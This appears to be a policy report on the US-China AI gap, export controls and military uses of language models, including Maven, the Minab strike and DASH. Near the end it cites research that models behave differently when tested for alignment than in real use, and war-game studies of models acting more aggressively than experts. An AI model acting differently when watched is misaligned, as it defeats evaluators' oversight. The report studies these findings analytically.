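| Rhodium Group | US stock against all that Chinese firms can use, projected for 2027 | US 6 to 7 times China |

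The gap in computing power between the United States and China has been widening. According to Epoch AI figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new computing power was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are slower.

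Estimates of China's total computing power are less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in late November 2026, estimates that Chinese firms rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad and that this is a fifth of their supply, which implies 6 million. Adding the rented chips and Huawei's estimated 2026 output to the 2 million gives about 4 million. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers may account for the rest, or the gap may come from differences in method. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

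A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much one laboratory can use in a single training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. At a quarter of its peak speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. No released Chinese model had used that much computation by October, and a shortage of chips can't be the only reason. Chips that are busy serving customers can't be used for training, and Chinese developers have yet to show that Huawei's systems can sustain a run of that length.

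### The lag in months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, but outside estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

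All of these compare released models, so they miss any that laboratories keep private. They also go out of date quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but ninth by September. By late November, the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although a recent change to Artificial Analysis's method had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

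The gap looks almost closed on other measures. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Wilkins's *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* quotes a Stanford report that puts the American lead at 2.7 percent in March on rankings from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

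The Arena percentage means very little. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores behind it, 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a score is arbitrary, and only the difference of 39 points matters. On the usual formula for such ratings, it gives the American model's chance of winning a comparison:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American answer in chat 56 percent of the time, which is a small lead. But chat is a poor guide to long technical tasks, and a joint US-UK assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber work. LiveBench doesn't separate the leading models well because their scores, 83.4 and 81.1, are bunched near the top of the test. The lag in months is a better measure for policy because it is roughly how long an American government has before a rival obtains a similar model.

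### Why a large gap in chips makes a small gap in time

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Pilz and colleagues argue that each such efficiency gain has two effects. An "access effect" lets followers reach capabilities that only leaders had, and a "performance effect" lets leaders reach new capabilities by using the same methods on more chips. The second effect is a reason to doubt the common inference that efficiency gains defeat chip restrictions by letting a country with few chips do more with them.

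Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and some capability needs 50, so only the leader has it. A new method then makes every unit do ten times as much. The follower now has the equivalent of 100 old units, so it gains that capability and can do everything else the leader could do before. The leader has the equivalent of 1,000, still ten times as much as the follower, and can do things the follower can't.

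The same reasoning turns a gap in chips into a gap in time. If the leader's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of g each year, a follower that uses the same methods with 1/R of the chips will be behind by

lag in years = ln R / ln g

Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. These figures imply that g is about 13. Each doubling of the gap in chips then adds only about three and a quarter months to the lag. The formula is crude and its inputs come second-hand from Heffernan, but it explains why countries with very unequal numbers of chips produce models only months apart.

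Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how quickly efficiency has improved. It ranked third in July 2026, above the year-old Grok 4, although even the largest Chinese model released by October had used only about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A twenty-fivefold gain in one year almost certainly overstates the improvement from better algorithms alone, because Grok 4 performed worse than expected for its compute and Kimi K3 may have learned from stronger models.

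Pilz and colleagues assume that new methods spread. Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs, but American laboratories, which are ahead, publish less and so may keep some gains to themselves. A shortage of chips also slows discovery, because researchers need them to test ideas. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to experiment, which makes it harder for the laboratories to recruit from the United States.

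### Distillation

The formula predicts a lag of 13 months for a sixteenfold gap, but the measured lag is about half that. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference mostly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers (and the reasoning steps, where it can see them) and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then avoids much of the expensive trial and error that the first developer needed to find out what good answers look like.

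On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic said that month that it had stopped distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked another attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes in the model's design. The public accusers are the American government and companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders cannot easily check a laboratory's training data. The estimate that distillation recovers half the gap is also partly a residual, so any Chinese engineering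 skill that the formula misses would count as distillation.

Distillation can only partly replace chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it mainly helps with post-training, the refinement of a finished base model, while a new flagship model still needs a large pre-training run. A developer can only copy a model that it can query, so distillation alone won't put a follower ahead. American companies are also making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if these defences hold.

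### Rented, smuggled and licensed chips

Chinese developers' most valuable foreign chips are probably the ones they rent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of what Chinese firms could use for frontier training, because they tend to sit in larger clusters. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents roughly match what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and seven months earlier it had put the rented share of China's total at over a third.

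The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens this supply. ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the delay it causes in Chinese firms reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so BIS would have to stop about half of it to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title. About 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, which makes this easier. But the rule exempts systems that only recommend content, and the firm that runs the two largest centres gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a popular short-video service, probably ByteDance. A generous reading of the exemption could leave much of the capacity unaffected.

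The delay is also in compute, and ChinaTalk expects the effect on capability to be smaller, since followers can distil and copy.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were diverted into China through 2025. The estimate draws partly on public indictments and press reports, and its median falls within the ranges that CNAS and ChinaTalk give. Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than three times Horinger's capacity, though smuggled chips scattered among many owners are less useful than the same number in one building.

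Licensed sales could outweigh everything else. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to an article opposing such sales published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Three million is a hypothetical figure, but ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision. H200s are no longer the newest chips, but the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful known clusters ran mainly on chips of that generation in December 2025.

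### Chinese chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each is much slower than an Nvidia chip, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce. The share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

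Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly), and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips rely on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, and half use a slower type. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes for it, the share would be about 11 percent.

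Export controls also limit China's processors by keeping the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. Nvidia can therefore fit about twice as many transistors as Huawei into the same area, and probably will until 2030. Huawei is compensating with larger packages and by linking more chips together, but Epoch AI still expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years for the rest of the decade. The forecast doesn't cover other Chinese companies that make AI chips.

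Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If the Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users and doesn't currently plan to train on them. That is about half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s. Serving users on Huawei chips would also free Nvidia chips for training.

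Reports of training on Chinese chips are more mixed. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei's, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

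### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group projects the gap under two American policies. In the transactional one, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent computing power through the large American cloud providers. In the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on rental and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 chips. Under both policies, the projected gap for 2030 depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

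The last column of the table shows the lag that the difference in chips alone would produce, before any distillation. It comes from the lag formula, using Rhodium's 2030 figures and g = 13.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Implied lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times | 7.5 months |
| Transactional | Grows quickly | 7 times | 3 times | 5 months |
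| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times | 13 months |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12 times | 5 times | 7.5 months |

By 2030, a strict policy with fast growth in Chinese chip production leaves the same chip gap as a transactional policy with slow growth, so Chinese factories matter about as much as American policy. The factories matter less in 2027, when strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold. The formula converts that doubling into about three more months of lag, a modest gain for such a large change in chips. If progress slows, each ratio will correspond to a longer lag.

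Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei makes the slow-growth rows look more likely, at least until 2028. Rhodium also says both policies would first require closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House push policy in both directions.

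### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

Critics of the restrictions can point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot built models close to the frontier while the restrictions were in force. Based on the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, The Business Times questioned whether the restrictions are useful.

Many Chinese laboratories trained on American chips that they bought before a rule changed, rented abroad or obtained in other ways, so their models don't show that good models need few advanced chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can legally import. If he is right, the success of these models is evidence that the controls failed to keep the chips from them, and it doesn't show what the same laboratories would have achieved without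 the chips.

Supporters of the controls cite the developers' own statements. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem has never been money, but chip bans. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described shortages. A company that is behind has reason to blame export rules, but these statements are consistent with the chip counts.

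Money probably matters more than DeepSeek's chief executive suggests. Brookings names limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the big American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. If both sides could buy the same chips at the same prices, that difference alone would eventually give the American companies 7.5 times as much computing power. Under the lag formula, a gap of that size would put Chinese models a little over nine months behind, compared with 13 months for a sixteenfold gap. So the controls may account for only about four of the 13 months, and distillation has probably offset some of those. The four-month figure is likely to be an underestimate, since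 Chinese companies spend less partly because they can't buy the chips they want.

The November rule should provide better evidence. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but it was behind schedule by 26 November, and one of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. The rule may not have caused Zhipu's delay. It had been in force for only a week, and existing providers still had almost three months to obtain licences, so a model due in November should have been nearly finished before the rule applied. Zhipu may have lost rented chips earlier, as providers grew nervous, or the delay may be unrelated to the restrictions. If Moonshot's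 next two releases arrive on time, the restriction probably had little effect.

### Do the controls make China self-sufficient?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that controls push China to build its own chips. He called DeepSeek's shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. On this view, chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, which gives Washington leverage that it loses once they switch to Chinese chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, but some people in China's industry say much the same. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told the news agency AFP that the November restrictions were "a huge boost" that made everyone more determined to switch. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba also expect to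 rely more on domestic chips.

The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't meet even existing demand because it lacks the manufacturing equipment to produce AI chips at scale, so more customers would not lead to more chips. It adds that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Rhodium also notes that Beijing has tried to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant.

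The reply is persuasive about manufacturing, because the supply of memory and chipmaking machines limits Huawei's output today and enthusiasm in Shanghai does not increase that supply. It is weaker on software, which improves when many skilled people use it and report problems. Until recently, the best Chinese developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Zhipu and DeepSeek are now working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Once they have rewritten their code for those chips, they may not return to Nvidia even if Washington lets them.

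Chan expects a wider gap with American models in the near term and a Chinese industry that is less exposed to foreign restrictions later. A government that expects the next few years of AI to matter most might find that trade acceptable. It looks worse if the competition lasts for decades, because a restriction loses its effect once the other side has a good enough substitute.

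## What can a language model add to intelligence, planning and weapons development?

A lead of several months in AI gives a military advantage only if the newer model is noticeably better at military work. The best evidence comes from the United States, whose forces used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials, contractors and journalists have described the targeting software in some detail, but they have described its total effect much more clearly than Claude's contribution.

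### Sorting and summarising intelligence

Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can examine. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Analysts also had to consult several unconnected systems, and sometimes printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, recalls that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

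Cukor was the founding director of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to automate some of this work. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system puts satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer vision models recognise objects in the images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people check the labels.

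Computer vision is an older and narrower technology than a language model, and developers often train it for a single task. It makes many mistakes. Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets there because of camouflage.

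The language model mostly handles text. An analyst uploads documents or asks a question in ordinary English, the software gives the model the relevant material, and the model writes a summary or an answer for the analyst to check. A former Maven technology chief says that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time, such as the same trucks returning to a depot every week. Another tool searches the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

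This plausibly saves a lot of reading, but CSIS gives no error rate for the summaries. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

In one publicly reported mistake, in spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot drew on public sources and classified intercepts and wrongly identified the material as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* is based on a report by CNN, which could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

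This case shows that a machine-written summary can read just as smoothly when a key fact is wrong, though one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens. Someone has to check the summary against the original documents to find such errors, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

### Planning strikes and ranking targets

After Maven has a possible target, the work goes roughly like this:

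1. An officer selects the target on the map.
2. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
3. The officer picks one and orders the strike.
4. Sensors and damage reports show the result, and the software produces a new target list.

Staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving details from one to another by hand, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. Putting everything in one program saves much of the time this took, whether or not the program contains a language model. Ranking aircraft by fuel and distance is an ordinary calculation that doesn't require a language model either.

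Accounts differ on what Claude adds. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* gives it the largest role. Two people familiar with the system told the newspaper that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a model that scans and summarises documents.

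These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that computer vision spots a missile launcher, a database supplies its coordinates and Claude writes the ranked list. One official could fairly say that Maven and Claude suggested the target, and another could fairly say that Claude did not create it.

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000. That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the comparison sets an exercise against a real war, and sensors and networks had improved for some twenty years in between. Claude played no part in this result. The exercises took place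 in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024.

One estimate does separate the effects of the two technologies. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further fivefold gain. CSIS takes this estimate from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, reporting on an extract from the book, gives the same gains in targets per day. The table compares those figures with the average daily number of targets in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House count behind that average, which was more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

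| | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Before Maven, by officials' account | Under 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
| With language models as well | 5,000 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | Over 1,000 |
| Iran, average over the first 38 days | About 340 |

In the first 24 hours, US forces struck about as many targets as officials say computer vision alone allows, and afterwards they struck far fewer. So 5,000 is probably the number of targets the staff can process, and something else, such as aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets, limited the strikes. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

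Many targets also predated the software. Albergotti reports that Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, keeps a target list compiled over decades. He says AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets, while people choose fixed sites in advance.

The language model may therefore have added nothing to the number of strikes. It could still have saved staff time or helped commanders choose better targets, but nobody has published figures on either. A faster pace of strikes also doesn't win a war by itself. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

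### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

Outdated intelligence was fairly clearly the main cause of the Minab school strike, though most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base and was fenced or walled off from it between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and that Central Command officers used the data to set the coordinates. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early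 as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The targeting software also carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

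How far AI contributed is in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. In later leaks from the Pentagon's internal inquiry, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed the order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets, and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

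Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the Minab strike, it built tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes further than most outlets, saying Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

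The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. None of these accounts traces the error to Claude.

Minab is therefore weak evidence for or against language models. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. The school had its own website, and a language model with internet access could have found it in seconds. But someone would have had to give the model that task for each of the thousand or so targets and act on the answers. Maven's map can mark schools as places not to strike, but only where its data identify them as schools.

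### Planning with and without the software

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, software companies build a planning tool in about two weeks, and the Air Force compares the tool's plans with those of military staff.

The US Air Force held its DASH 2 experiment in Las Vegas in August 2025. The machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though the department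 says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 percent.

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, far more than a commander can read. If 70 percent were valid, somebody would have to find the 90 that were wrong. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in September that the errors in AI plans from these experiments were often subtle, which makes them harder to catch than absurd ones. One official told the outlet that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

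The results of DASH 3 were better. According to Nellis Air Force Base, the tools took under a minute to produce courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Among the best tools' plans, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The team's director said in Breaking Defense (2026) that the team saw no hallucinations, or invented facts.

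The gap of 49 percentage points is very large, but the comparison favours the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The best human team might have done much better than 48 percent. The people also worked from scratch by hand. Conventional planning software without AI would have been a fairer comparison, since many staffs could use it instead.

DASH is decent evidence that software can speed up planning, but much weaker evidence that large language models are responsible for the gain. Computers have long been good at working out routes, fuel and timing, and a planning tool can do that with ordinary optimisation methods. A language model might only turn the commander's request into a form the optimiser can use and then explain the result.

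### War games

Planning also involves choosing a strategy against an opponent who responds, which is a different problem from finding the nearest available aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "simulating battle scenarios" during the Iran strikes (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Johansson and Riihonen also list war games in which a model plays the adversary among the possible uses, but they recommend human supervision because language models reason poorly.

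*Not Yet* (2026) tested people and language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament. In this game, each player secretly divides a fixed force among several places, and the larger force wins each place. The people did better, whether they faced only a few model-written strategies or the numbers on each side were equal. The most successful human players concentrated on five places but kept some force in four weaker ones. The models' plans looked sensible but were badly matched to what opponents did, so a planner who judged them by how they read would probably overrate them.

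*WGSR-Bench* (2025) used 1,208 questions about strategy and computer war games in which an agent built on a language model played against the game platform's demonstration opponents. Across 16 scenarios, the agent won 41 percent of the time on average, with 63 percent against the blue side but only 19 percent against the red side. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red. A gap this large suggests the scenarios favour one side, so the 41 percent average may reflect the scenarios more than the agent's skill.

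*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, describes earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's framing easily swayed them. They also failed to reflect real differences between opponents, a serious fault in a tool meant to imitate an adversary.

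Language models from different companies can behave differently in the same strategic situation. *AI Arms and Influence* also describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which models played tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Claude was more flexible. A military staff that switched suppliers might therefore get different advice about the same crisis.

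These results come from war games, and some of the models are already old. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this problem. Still, the evidence from the war games that language models improve strategy is much weaker than the evidence from DASH that software speeds up staff work.

### Research on weapons

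Weapons designers use supercomputers, which were one of BIS's concerns in 2022, to simulate physics. A simulation divides a warhead, engine or wing into millions of small cells and calculates how the pressure, temperature and material in each cell change over tiny time steps. It does this by solving equations, without a language model. Restricting chips could therefore slow weapons design even if language models contributed nothing to it, and evidence that simulation helps designers doesn't show that language models help them too.

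A language model can help the scientists who run the simulations. It can find earlier research, write or repair the program, set up a series of runs, summarise the results and suggest what to try next. Scientists and programmers used to do all of this themselves, and they still have to check the model's work against physical tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models at the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. He lists "modeling and simulation" among Claude's national security uses. The statement shows that American agencies use Claude for such work, but it comes from the company that sells the model and doesn't measure how much the model helps.

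Language models probably help weapons programmes most by writing software, because they do it well and modern weapons contain a lot of it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, praised the coding abilities of Claude and OpenAI's Codex in March 2026. CSIS thinks the government may already use AI agents to write parts of Maven, but neither the government nor its contractors have publicly confirmed this.

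Much of the public debate about AI and weapons concerns novices, as did part of President Biden's 2023 order. A novice may fail for lack of one piece of knowledge, so a single good answer could make a hopeless project feasible. A state with an existing programme already has that knowledge and usually needs things such as materials, factories and time on test ranges.

Suppose a missile takes ten years to develop, including two years of software and analysis. A model that halved the time for that work would shorten development by one year, or 10 percent, because everything else would take as long as before. That might matter a great deal to a government in an arms race, but the model could make a much larger difference to a novice.

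In some ways, a state can get more out of a model than a novice can. Its scientists can recognise wrong answers, it has private test data to give the model, and it can build and test what the model proposes. A small benefit to each engineer also adds up when thousands use the model.

There is very little public evidence on how much states gain from language models. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices are a poor guide to how much it would help a weapons laboratory. A useful trial would compare two teams of experienced weapons designers with security clearances, only one of them using the model, and would need a government willing to publish the result. Officials may have run such trials in secret. Until a result is published, claims that language models greatly speed up a state's weapons research rest mainly on what the models do for civilian scientists and programmers.

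### Do the gains grow with training compute?

A chip restriction would usually leave an armed force with a weaker model rather than no model, so the most important evidence for export policy would compare a stronger model with a weaker one on the same military task. None of the figures from Maven and DASH come from such a comparison. The 20-person targeting cell worked without Claude, the reported fivefold gain compares Maven with and without language models, and DASH compared software with people.

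War-game studies compare models, but the models differ in data and training methods as well as in compute. *AI Arms and Influence* found "striking parallels" between the personalities of its models and those of the earlier generation in the prisoner's dilemma study. This suggests that some strategic habits carry over from one generation to the next, though the finding concerns the models' style rather than their skill.

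A stronger model would very likely make some difference. It should misread fewer documents and write better code, and avoiding even one mistake like the one about the Chinese ship could matter enormously. But summarising, like translation, may reach a point where further improvement is hard to notice. The larger of the two gains that officials claim for Maven, the tenfold one, also came from computer vision rather than language models. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026), a Georgetown researcher who favours stricter controls, thinks that language models and decision-support systems need advanced chips but that computer vision does not necessarily need them.

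The Pentagon may soon be able to make the comparison itself. Maven has relied on Claude alone, because few models were available on classified networks. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. If Palantir connects several of them to Maven, officials could plant errors in a set of old intelligence files, give every model the same files and count how many errors each one finds. The best test would compare two sizes of model from the same company, since they would probably differ least in everything except compute.

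## How much do the strongest models add to cyber operations?

Cyber operations allow a comparison between stronger and weaker models on the same job, which is lacking for targeting and planning. States break into computer networks to steal secrets or to disable things an opponent relies on. Most of this work is reading and writing text and code, which language models do well. Testers can give many models the same problem, and the results are fairly easy to score because a model either gains control of a machine or doesn't.

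In a short test, the model might have to produce an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A cyber range is a much longer test in which the model has to work through a simulated network, step by step, from a starting point to a goal.

### Kimi K3 against the best American models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, and its American counterpart CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on both kinds of test.

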